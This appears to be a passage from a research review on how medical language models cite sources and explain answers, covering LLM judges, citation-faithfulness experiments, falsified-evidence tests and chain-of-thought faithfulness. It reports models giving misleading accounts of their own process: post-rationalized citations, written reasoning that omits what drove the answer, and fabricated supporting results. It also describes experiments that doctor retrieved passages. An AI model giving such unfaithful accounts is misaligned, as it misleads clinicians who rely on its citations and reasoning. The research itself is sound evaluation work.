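Most of the weak models' failures came before the judge assessed whether a quotation supported its claim. Gpt-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and about a third of its quotations did not match the source. Claude-opus-5's failures came almost entirely at the support step. Across all 14 models, the judge read 7,049 claims with verified quotations and found two contradictions and 118 claims with no support. Nearly all the claims that failed at this step had partial support from their quotations, and a hurried reader is most likely to miss this kind of failure.

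### Why the quotations fall short

The search results suggest that the main fault is in how the model chooses quotations. Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the model was given, but it quoted too little or the wrong part.

Long sentences explain some of this. More than half of claude-opus-5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long, compared with under a third of gpt-5.4's, and longer sentences contain more details for a quotation to support. But among claims of under 25 words, claude-opus-5's quotations still fully supported only 59%, compared with 81% for gpt-5.4, and the gap was wider among longer claims.

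The prompt was also partly responsible, because it asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", claude-opus-5's share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and gpt-5-mini's from 78.3% to 88.6%. Quotations became about 27% longer on average. A developer could get much of this improvement by changing one sentence of the prompt, but the clinician would have more to read.

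The 85.1% figure is probably somewhat high because, after the search, software confirmed that each new passage appeared in the guideline, but nobody checked again that it filled the gap in the claim. Finding a supporting passage afterwards also doesn't prove that the model took its claim from there, since it could have learned these well-known guidelines in training.

Claude-opus-5's score of 37.1%, however, was the lowest of three runs. It scored 43.4% and 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole test, and remained far behind the best models each time.

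All these results come from favourable conditions, because the question writer worked from the guidelines and the guidelines contained an answer to each question. Zhang and colleagues expect that performance could be lower when the evidence is missing.

### What an LLM judge can see

Nearly all the figures on how often cited sources support the answers come from LLM judges, because expert labelling is slow and expensive. A judge's reliability depends first on the text it is given.

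Ahmed and colleagues asked three models to judge how verifiable 108 answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 had written all the answers, a third of them using the database of linked facts, a third using ordinary passages from similar sources, and a third using no documents. The judges saw the answers but were not told whether the references were real. The average score was 4.59 for answers based on the database, 4.58 for those based on passages and 4.34 for those written without documents, although only the answers based on the database had any PubMed numbers that a reader could verify. The judges also did not agree with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was −0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

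Ahmed and colleagues repeated the ratings after giving each judge the PubMed look-up results, which showed which cited papers existed, their titles and whether they were relevant. The database answers stayed at 4.65, but the answers based on passages fell to 1.43 and those without documents fell to 1.38. Agreement rose to 0.89. In the first round, the judges evidently rated how well referenced the text looked.

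The second round's result is less impressive than it looks, because the record contained most of the answer. The passages also came without PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. Three neurologists rated some of the same answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they still saw a difference, but a smaller one. The most senior gave the database answers an average of 4.00 and those without documents 2.35. The other two gave averages of 3.69 against 3.03, and 3.80 against 2.50.

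This experiment discredits judges that rate citations from the answer alone. It does not apply directly to SourceCheckup or to Zhang and colleagues' study, whose judges compared each claim with the source text. Some evaluations fall in between, such as the computer science benchmark examined in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), whose judge can give a citation half credit when the judge has only the source's title.

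### How well judges match human readers

When a judge has the source text, its verdicts can be compared with those of people who read the same text. The table shows how far four studies made this comparison. Kappa, introduced with MedCite, measures agreement beyond chance. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) studies citation failures in general-purpose search systems.

| Study | Human check | Judge and humans | Humans with one another |
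|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 version | 284 pairs, three doctors | 88% | 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 pairs, two of the researchers | 91% and 89% (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) | 91% (kappa 0.85) |
| MedCite | Medical doctors | kappa 0.62 for recall, 0.54 for precision | kappa 0.83 and 0.66 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | 200 samples for each of five measures, three annotators | kappa 0.79 to 0.88 | Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.81 |

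Except in MedCite, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, which is a reasonable basis for comparing systems when the differences are large. But the checks vary in quality. Zhang and colleagues' annotators did not know the judge's verdicts, while Wu and colleagues describe their doctors as scoring whether the model's decision was correct, so the doctors may have seen that decision first and been influenced by it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), part of a long-running series of search evaluations, tested whether this matters by having people label support both from scratch and with GPT-4o's label in view.

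Wu and colleagues also gave doctors 110 pairs that the judge had marked as unsupported, and the doctors confirmed 105 of them, so the judge was rarely wrong when it marked a pair as unsupported. The check doesn't measure how many unsupported statements the judge missed, because the doctors saw none of the pairs that it had passed.

High agreement can also hide errors that are all in the same direction. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of 70, whenever a human annotator disagreed with the judge, the human was more lenient. Of the 30 pairs that the judge marked as partly supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other five. If the same proportion held among claude-opus-5's 399 partly supported claims, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37% to about 46%. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise correction, but the true share is probably higher than the published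 one.

Other judges were even stricter. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the grading with grok-4.3, the share of claude-opus-5's quoted claims rated as fully supported fell from the original judge's 37.8% to 29.6%, and gemini-3.8-flash's share fell from 73.5% to 53.6%. Claude-opus-5 remained far behind gpt-5.4 under every judge, so the comparison between them is much more reliable than either score.

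### One set of answers, several error rates

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of checker affects measured citation support, which they call "faithfulness". They ran five automated checkers on the same answers to scientific questions, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. A company could therefore cut its reported error rate about sixfold by switching checkers, without improving any citations.

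The checkers differ mainly in strictness. On 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. Goo and colleagues attribute most of the rise in the error rate to strict checkers rejecting good citations.

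The checkers also flagged different citations. Among the three that give a graded score, agreement on what to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30, so two checkers that each flagged 100 citations would have only 27 to 30 in common. Whether a clinical product showed a warning beside a citation would therefore depend heavily on which checker the developer had installed.

Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect checker whose error rate is at least partly known. People first label a set of citations, and the checker gives each unsupported one a score for how likely it is to be supported. With $n$ unsupported examples and a tolerance $\alpha$ for missed cases, the developer puts their scores in ascending order and sets the threshold at position

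$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The system then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 examples and a tolerance of 10%, $k$ is 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among those scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold.

The guarantee covers only the share of bad citations that the system catches. A poor checker can meet it by flagging many good citations too, which would leave clinicians with more to check. The guarantee also holds only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues found that it weakens when the unsupported citations in use differ in difficulty from those in the labelled set, so a hospital that wanted the guarantee for its own clinical answers would first need people to label unsupported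 citations from those answers.

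## Did the cited source shape the answer, or was it added afterwards?

All of these checkers compare a claim with its source, which can show that the source supports the claim but not where the claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argued in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that evaluations should therefore measure support and faithfulness separately.

By their definition, a faithful citation is one whose document was given to the model, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A guideline that mentions acetazolamide only as a treatment would therefore not be a faithful citation for a statement about prevention, even if the model had taken the drug's name from it. Few researchers had tried to test for the causal effect.

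In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One of its documents says Berlin is the capital, and another praises the city's nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from what it learned in training and then cited that document because it agreed, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. If it cited the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalized and wrong. A reader who opened the documents would see a problem only with the nightlife citation.

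### Three ways to test a citation

To find out whether a passage affected the answer, someone has to change the passages, ask the same question again and compare the two outputs. Suppose a system answers "acetazolamide" and cites passage 2, a guideline. The table lists three possible changes.

| Change | If the output changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passage 2 | The passage contributed to the answer | Another passage or parametric knowledge was enough without it |
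| Replace "acetazolamide" with another drug in every passage | A model that names the new drug is following the passages | A model that still names acetazolamide is using parametric knowledge, at least when the passages contradict it |
| Copy a few words of the answer into an irrelevant passage | A citation that moves to that passage depends on matching words, not on meaning | The citation withstood this test, but the answer may still come from parametric knowledge |

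Removing a passage or changing a fact tests where the answer comes from, while planting words tests how the model chooses its citation. Studies often report only one of these results and call it "faithfulness."

### Removing the passage

Jain and Vedam (2026) ran the removal test in *CUE-R* on general-knowledge questions that need facts from more than one article. With five passages, a small open model, Qwen-3 8B, answered 58.5% of 200 questions correctly. When Jain and Vedam removed one passage, preferably a relevant one that the model had reported using, it answered 28.5% correctly. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 69% to 48% on 100 questions. Both models relied on the passages for many of their answers.

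An answer that stays the same when a source is removed is harder to interpret, because another source may support the same answer. Jain and Vedam took 51 questions for which the search had found at least two relevant passages, and removed each passage alone and then both together. In 7 of the 51 (13.7%), neither single removal changed the answer, but removing both made it wrong. The same could happen with two guidelines that both recommend acetazolamide. A tester who removed them one at a time would see no change and conclude that neither mattered, although the system needed one of them.

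An answer that stays the same after the cited passage is removed does not prove that the model ignored the passage the first time. The model may have taken the fact from the passage, then fallen back on parametric knowledge once the passage was gone. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. In their account, a faithful citation implies that if someone alters the relevant information, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one by another route.

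### Changing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, falsified the passages instead of removing them. They replaced a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, typically a date, with a false one throughout the passages, then asked the question again. They counted an answer with the false value as coming from the passages and an answer with the original value as coming from what the model had learned in training. Across six small open models, the original value appeared in 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable cases. In the one model family they tested at several sizes, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest.

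Readers could not tell from the answers which claims came from the passages and which came from the model's parametric knowledge. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from parametric knowledge carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

How often a model keeps its original answer depends on how implausible the false date is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, a 7-billion-parameter model kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it did so in 16.3%. The size of the edit can't affect where the original answers came from, so the difference must reflect how readily the model rejects an unlikely date. The test therefore measures resistance to false evidence as well as the origin of the answer. The largest model in the family often gave a more useful response than either keeping its original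 answer or adopting the false date. In about a quarter of cases, it gave both the date in the passage and the date it had learned in training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

Abbas and colleagues also tested ways to detect claims from parametric knowledge that don't require editing the passages. Scores based on removing one passage at a time did only a little better than chance. An automated support checker did no better than chance, which they attribute to post-rationalization, since the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary passages better than their edited ones, none of which contained the original date. On the edited passages, the checker, a small model, also seems to have missed plain contradictions that a stronger judge might catch. With unedited passages, though, even a perfect judge would find that a correct post-rationalized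 citation fully supports the claim.

### Planting words in an irrelevant passage

Wallat and colleagues used the planting test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They asked it questions from real users that Wikipedia can answer, and gave it five passages with each question. They then picked a phrase the model had cited a source for, usually two to four words long, and added it to the end of a different passage. Finally, they asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

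When they planted the phrase in a random passage from elsewhere, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. It did so in 57% of cases when the passage was one it had judged relevant but had not cited, and in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. These percentages cover only the 63–70% of reruns in which the phrase appeared again in the answer.

The paper's abstract summarises this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is how often the model cited a doctored passage in an experiment designed to provoke that error, so it doesn't measure how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

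Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. A model might have cited the doctored passage without the planted words, so they ran the same context without them and subtracted:

$$\text{attributable rate}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

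The second term, the citation rate without the planted words, is zero for a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, because deleting those words restores the original prompt and the model gives its original answer. For a passage from an unrelated question, the rate was 0.2%. The control matters most when the answer already cites the passage elsewhere. If a researcher counts any citation to that passage, the planted rate of 79% to 90% looks alarming, but the rate without planting is 100% because the researcher chose those passages for being cited.

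Khan and Bhuyan's main measure covers cases where the doctored passage was originally uncited. In these cases, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions. The rate was 9.1% on a third Wikipedia-based set and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. Because the rate varies between question sets, a single rate can't describe a model in general, and none of these rates can be used to predict the rate for clinical guidelines.

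In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still among its passages.

The citation is plainly bad, but the case does not show where the answer came from. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, that a model following an instruction to answer from the passages could cite the cartoon passage because the planted words are in it. They did not check by hand how often this reading applies.

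Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rate of post-rationalization as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement. This is unsurprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave every agent the same passages. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which studied medical agents that run their own searches, found that rewarding only the outcome made the agents' reasoning less well grounded in what they retrieved.

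### Inside a model as it cites

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it adds a citation. They ran each question through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how this changed the model's probability of opening a citation bracket.

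One of their prompts contains the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asks for the capital of Uganda. Early in its processing, the model detects that "Uganda" in the question also appears in the document. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the activation at its word "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, the activation at "Kampala" should have mattered most, but it was not among the most influential.

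When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers barely changed. Citing therefore seems to be at least partly separate from answering, and to depend heavily on whether the question and the document mention the same thing. A guideline on acute mountain sickness would meet that condition for almost any question about the illness, even one it didn't answer.

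This evidence comes from one small model given one short document at a time. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

Of these experiments, only those in *MedAgent-R1* are medical. The others used general-knowledge questions, mostly with small open models. They show that post-rationalization occurs and how to look for it, but not how often it occurs in a clinical product.

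### Trials of ladders and mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested what models do with false medical evidence. They started from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each accompanied by the randomized trials that experts had judged sufficient to answer it. The questions came from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. For each question, the researchers had a model replace the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with something from each of four categories:

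- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real medical treatment, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

They discarded three toxic items because the model refused to write them, which left 809. They call the set MedCounterFact.

Nine models answered whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or whether this was uncertain. The main measure is the *evidence adherence rate*, the share of answers that match the experts' conclusion about the original treatment. A high rate is not necessarily good. Suppose the trials found that a drug raised the cure rate, and the drug's name is then replaced with "mustard gas". A model that reads the altered trials and answers "higher" counts as adhering to the evidence.

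When the models saw only the question, replacing the treatment made them more uncertain and lowered adherence. When they also saw the trials, adherence stayed close to its level for the real treatments, whichever replacement the researchers used. Larger models were no more sensitive to the replacements than smaller ones, and a model with extra medical training was no more sensitive either. The researchers found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 outputs.

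Changing the prompt helped only a little. Even when told to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean toward "Uncertain" if they were not, no model chose "Uncertain" much more often than it did for the original treatments. The average increases were all below 13 percentage points. Asking the models to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Adding warnings from another model that had flagged implausible or dangerous evidence had only a slight effect in a test on two of the smaller models.

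Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from objects using Qwen2.5-7B's internal representation of each word. After "toaster" had appeared about six times in the doctored trials, the classifier labelled it a treatment. Mentions scattered through unrelated sentences from other trials did not have this effect, so the change came from the way the doctored trials used the word.

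Some of these results are less alarming than they seem. The researchers replaced the treatment's name but kept the rest of the text, including descriptions of what the doctors did. In one published answer, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that a "ladder" led more people to start HIV treatment, but it also described the "ladder" as starting treatment on the day of the HIV test. That was the real intervention, so the answer is a fair account of the trial with one wrong word. Adherence scores also need a baseline. The experts' answer was "no difference" for 46.3% of the questions, so a model that always gave that answer would score 46.3% without using the text.

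Some of the absurd answers did not come from following evidence. When GPT-5-mini had no trials to read, it stated that sarin, a nerve agent, improved patients' health status no more than self-management support did, and it described study results consistent with that claim.

### How far the question invites it

The questions follow the pattern "Given these studies, is the outcome higher, lower, or the same", so the model has to report what the studies found, not judge whether they are credible. In the multiple-choice version, the instructions define "higher" as what "the evidence shows", and reserve "uncertain" for evidence that is missing, imprecise or of very low certainty. A careful reader could therefore answer "higher" for mustard gas and correctly report what the text says. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually stick to the documents they receive, and do not claim to know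 where the limit should be.

The question's wording explains much of the adherence but not the missing warnings. The researchers also collected free-text answers, where the models could have added that mustard gas is a poison, but these answers rarely included any doubt either. The sceptical prompt explicitly listed implausible evidence as a reason to answer "Uncertain". This instruction had little effect, which is the strongest evidence in the study that the problem goes beyond the question's wording.

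In other settings, the prompt's wording has a very large effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models by giving them a document with a false statement, such as one about a film or book, and then asking about it. When the prompt told the models to rely only on the document, they repeated the false statement nearly every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they did so 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

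Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, made a similar comparison with medical exam questions. They edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong option, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any documents. The table shows how often models switched to that option when given the edited passage, on 1,000 questions in the style of the US licensing exam.

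| Model | Documents take priority | Own knowledge may override |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Average of seven commercial models | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Average of four small open models | 40.3% | 23.4% |

Telling GPT-5.6 to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even when they appear mistaken, more than doubled the rate at which it switched from a correct answer to a false one. Clinicians do not normally see this instruction, because the developer writes it.

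### When models ignore sources and when they follow them

Whether a model ignores its sources, as in some experiments, or accepts trials of bowling balls, as in others, depends largely on what it could have answered without the passages. If it learned a fact well in training, it can give that answer whatever the passages contain. No model has learned the result of a trial of ladders for HIV, so the supplied text is its only source for one. It has learned that ladders are not medicine, which is a reason to reject the question but doesn't help it choose between "higher" and "lower".

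Jeripity Venkata's results also fit this account. He had models state their own answer before they saw a contradicting document, and they switched to the document's answer more often on obscure facts than on famous ones. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false statement in 84.6% of cases for the least-known subjects and 53.8% for the best-known. The quality of the false evidence also matters. Some earlier studies swapped a single name in an otherwise unchanged passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while others wrote fluent false passages, and he attributes much of the disagreement among them to this difference. The strongest models may have resisted most of Zhou and colleagues' edits because the rest of the passage could still point to the right answer.

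The same system could therefore add a citation to one answer after the fact and depend entirely on its sources for the next. For a standard drug at a standard dose, the answer is likely to be right, but the citation is weak evidence of where it came from. For a new drug or a recent trial, the model has little other information to draw on, so the cited source is more likely to have shaped the answer, and any error in that source is more likely to reach the clinician.

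### Dependence on evidence and safety

Making a model depend more on its sources would reduce post-rationalization, but it would not make the answers safe. A model that always followed its passages would do well on tests that remove or change a fact in them, but it would also repeat their errors, such as a misprinted dose or a claim that mustard gas improved the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues measured part of this trade-off in a separate check on 500 questions with two small models. When told to prioritize the documents, the models gave up correct answers for false ones more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. The instruction did not clearly help them use accurate documents to correct answers they had initially gotten wrong.

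The knowledge a model learned in training lets it reject a misprint in a document, but can also lead it to ignore a guideline that has changed. The model should rely on a passage only if the passage is correct, and testing whether the passage influenced the answer does not measure its correctness.

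## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

The reasoning a model writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer, because the model generates this text the same way it generates a citation number. This applies even though the text can read like a colleague thinking aloud, moving from the findings to what they suggest and then to a conclusion. To check whether the written steps produced the answer, researchers change something and run the model again, much as they do with cited passages.

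*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, describes two studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead justified whatever option they had chosen. Lanham and colleagues edited a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. When they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12.

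Turpin and colleagues looked for influences on the model's answer that its written reasoning leaves out, and Lanham and colleagues looked for written steps that don't affect the answer. The same piece of reasoning can have both faults.

### An edit that the reasoning ignores

In August 2026, Xu, Gao and colleagues applied edits like these to medical questions in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks: MedQA (US licensing exam questions), MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose parameters are not public.

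The audit used 30 kinds of edit. Seventeen altered the model's reasoning, for example by cutting it short, deleting a step, changing a number or swapping two neighbouring steps. The model then had to continue from the altered text. The other thirteen altered the question. They dropped a sentence, changed the patient's age or sex, added an irrelevant fact, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", replaced "mild" with "severe", or moved an event in time. The model then answered the new question from scratch.

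In one published example, the question is which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the options are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B writes that the condition is acute mountain sickness and chooses acetazolamide. The researchers then change "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness that affects people who live at high altitude for years. In its new reasoning, the model writes that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness (AMS)" and again chooses acetazolamide.

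The *Chain-Decoupling Rate* (CDR) is the frequency of this outcome:

$$\mathrm{CDR}=P(\text{reasoning does not register the edit}\;\wedge\;\text{answer does not change})$$

Xu and colleagues calculated it for three types of edit: changing age or sex, negating findings and reversing severity. The 11 open models gave 10,615 answers to such questions, which divide as follows.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
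|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The overall CDR was therefore 72.9%, and it exceeded 68% in nine of the 11 models. The two exceptions were a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (50.9%) and Meditron-7B (25.6%). Their lower rates come mostly from answers that changed without any mention of the edit, so their reasoning was hardly more likely to mention it than that of the other models.

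Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning is "a documentation surface, not a causal record". Corrupting the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which, averaged over five kinds of edit, stayed within 1.6 percentage points of its original level in 11 of the 14 models, including all three closed ones. When nine of the open models answered directly, the median model was 0.4 points more accurate than when it reasoned first.

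### Misreading the question or misreporting the reasons

That conclusion needs some qualification, because two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and, for 98.5% of them, both thought the original answer still held or was at least arguable. In the mountain sickness question, for example, doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic form. Keeping the same answer is not an error if the right answer has not changed, so the evidence has to come from the reasoning, which did not reflect the edit in 89.5% of cases.

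This figure seems to be a sound measurement. The researchers' software searched the reasoning for the new word, and a check against human labels showed that it rarely missed a real mention but counted many false ones. A language model that judged by meaning gave a CDR of 74.3%. Some omissions may not be faults, because a good explanation need not mention the patient's age when age makes no difference. This does not apply to the mountain sickness reasoning, which restates the word the researchers had removed.

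Even so, a model that ignores an edit may still be reporting its reasoning accurately. Llama may really have treated the question as one about acute mountain sickness, in which case a clinician who read its reasoning would have a fair chance of spotting the word "acute" and catching the mistake. The 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit are closer to unfaithfulness. Only the edit had changed, so it must have affected the answer, but the reader would not learn this from the reasoning. The two clinicians rated 75 of the changed answers, and both considered 10 of them harmful. In one case, a model downgraded a sepsis-like illness to non-urgent after a change in the patient's age or sex.

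The two other tests also have weaknesses. In the test that corrupted the reasoning, the model could still see the question and could solve it again. Most of the corruptions were also mild. One inserted a remark about the order of operations in arithmetic, and none replaced one disease with another. In the test that left the reasoning out, Llama-3.1-8B was 12.1 points less accurate when it reasoned first than when it answered directly, and Qwen2.5-7B was 10.7 points less accurate. Differences this large would be very unlikely if the reasoning had no influence on the answer.

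Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean that the reasoning does not drive the choice of answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the reasoning misdescribes what did drive it. The CDR also provides no direct evidence about the models that clinicians are most likely to use, because the researchers saved only the final answer letter from the three closed models. Nobody could therefore check whether those models' reasoning reflected the edits.

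### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested more capable models. They split each model's reasoning into sentences, removed one sentence at a time, and asked the model to answer the question again using the remaining sentences. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also gave the model each sentence alone. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that still led to the same answer this way. If every step in a chain matters, necessity should be high and sufficiency low. The table shows results on MedQA for four of the 16 models.

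| Model | Correct answers | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 4.0% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6% | 64.6% | 22.1% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 26.2% | 73.2% | 24.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 486 questions in about six sentences each. One question describes a 61-year-old man with mottled skin on his feet and kidney injury two weeks after a cardiac catheterization. The model notes his raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, before diagnosing cholesterol embolization. According to Basu and Chakraborty, removing any single sentence like this one almost never changed the model's answer.

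The high necessity of the bottom two models does not necessarily show that they relied on their written steps. Nemotron-Ultra was right about a quarter of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among four options, and a model that is guessing may change its answer after any disturbance. Gemini's score is suspicious because Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, measured the same model at 89% on 100 MedQA questions. Basu and Chakraborty maintain that Gemini did reach wrong conclusions, but a gap that large suggests a fault in how they prompted the model or extracted its answers. OpenAI's o4-mini is a better example of a model whose steps seem to matter. On MedQA it had 24.4% necessity and got every answer correct, although its necessity on the five non-medical tasks was between 74% and 88%.

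Afolabi and colleagues ran their own removal test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They redacted one reasoning step at a time from the prompt and found that about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. They also report that redactions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its first rate is based on only eight questions and its second on 92. Overall accuracy fell by one to five points in all three models.

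### When several steps lead to the same answer

Necessity can also be low because steps are redundant, as it was when Jain and Vedam removed passages one at a time. Suppose a model reasons that a guideline recommends acetazolamide for preventing mountain sickness, and then that acetazolamide is the only drug on the list that speeds acclimatization. Either step alone would be enough, so removing one wouldn't change the answer. Necessity is therefore zero, although the model may have relied on both steps.

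In medical questions the overlap is usually greater, because the case description stays in the prompt. If researchers delete the sentence about the eosinophil count, the model can still get the count from the question. There may also be overlap inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when researchers block one internal route to an answer, another can take over, which they call the "Hydra Effect". Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the same objection to the test by Afolabi and colleagues, which is that removing single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information still available to the model.

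Basu and Chakraborty try to rule redundancy out. If a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, they argue, removing one step can disrupt at most one route in $k$, so

$$\text{necessity}\le\frac{1}{k}$$

On one task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1%. Rearranged, the inequality is $k\le 1/\text{necessity}$, which means at most 1,000 separate routes. The paper reverses this bound and infers that the model would need at least 1,000, which is absurd for such a simple task. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as the acetazolamide example shows.

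One of Basu and Chakraborty's own results also suggests that reasoning can matter as a whole even when no single step does, which they call "scaffolding". OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 76 points higher on MedQA when it wrote out its reasoning, yet removing a step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The size of the gain is doubtful because it implies that the model scored no more than 24% when answering directly, and a model of that quality should do better than chance. Still, a clinician could not conclude that the reasoning had no effect just from how rarely removing a step changed the answer.

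Redundancy therefore weakens the case against written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning led to the answer, because the scores would be just as low if the answer had been fixed before the model began to write.

### Removing findings from the question

Another approach is to delete the findings that the reasoning cites, rather than alter the reasoning itself. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and list the key clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for 23.3% of the cited concepts.

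In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, a newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnoses DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and expects a low level of parathyroid hormone. Removing the facial features from the case does not change its answer, but removing the heart defect does. Bolla and colleagues therefore count the heart defect as a real cause and the facial features as a rationalization. They also count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a real cause, but that is the model's conclusion and does not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what they removed.

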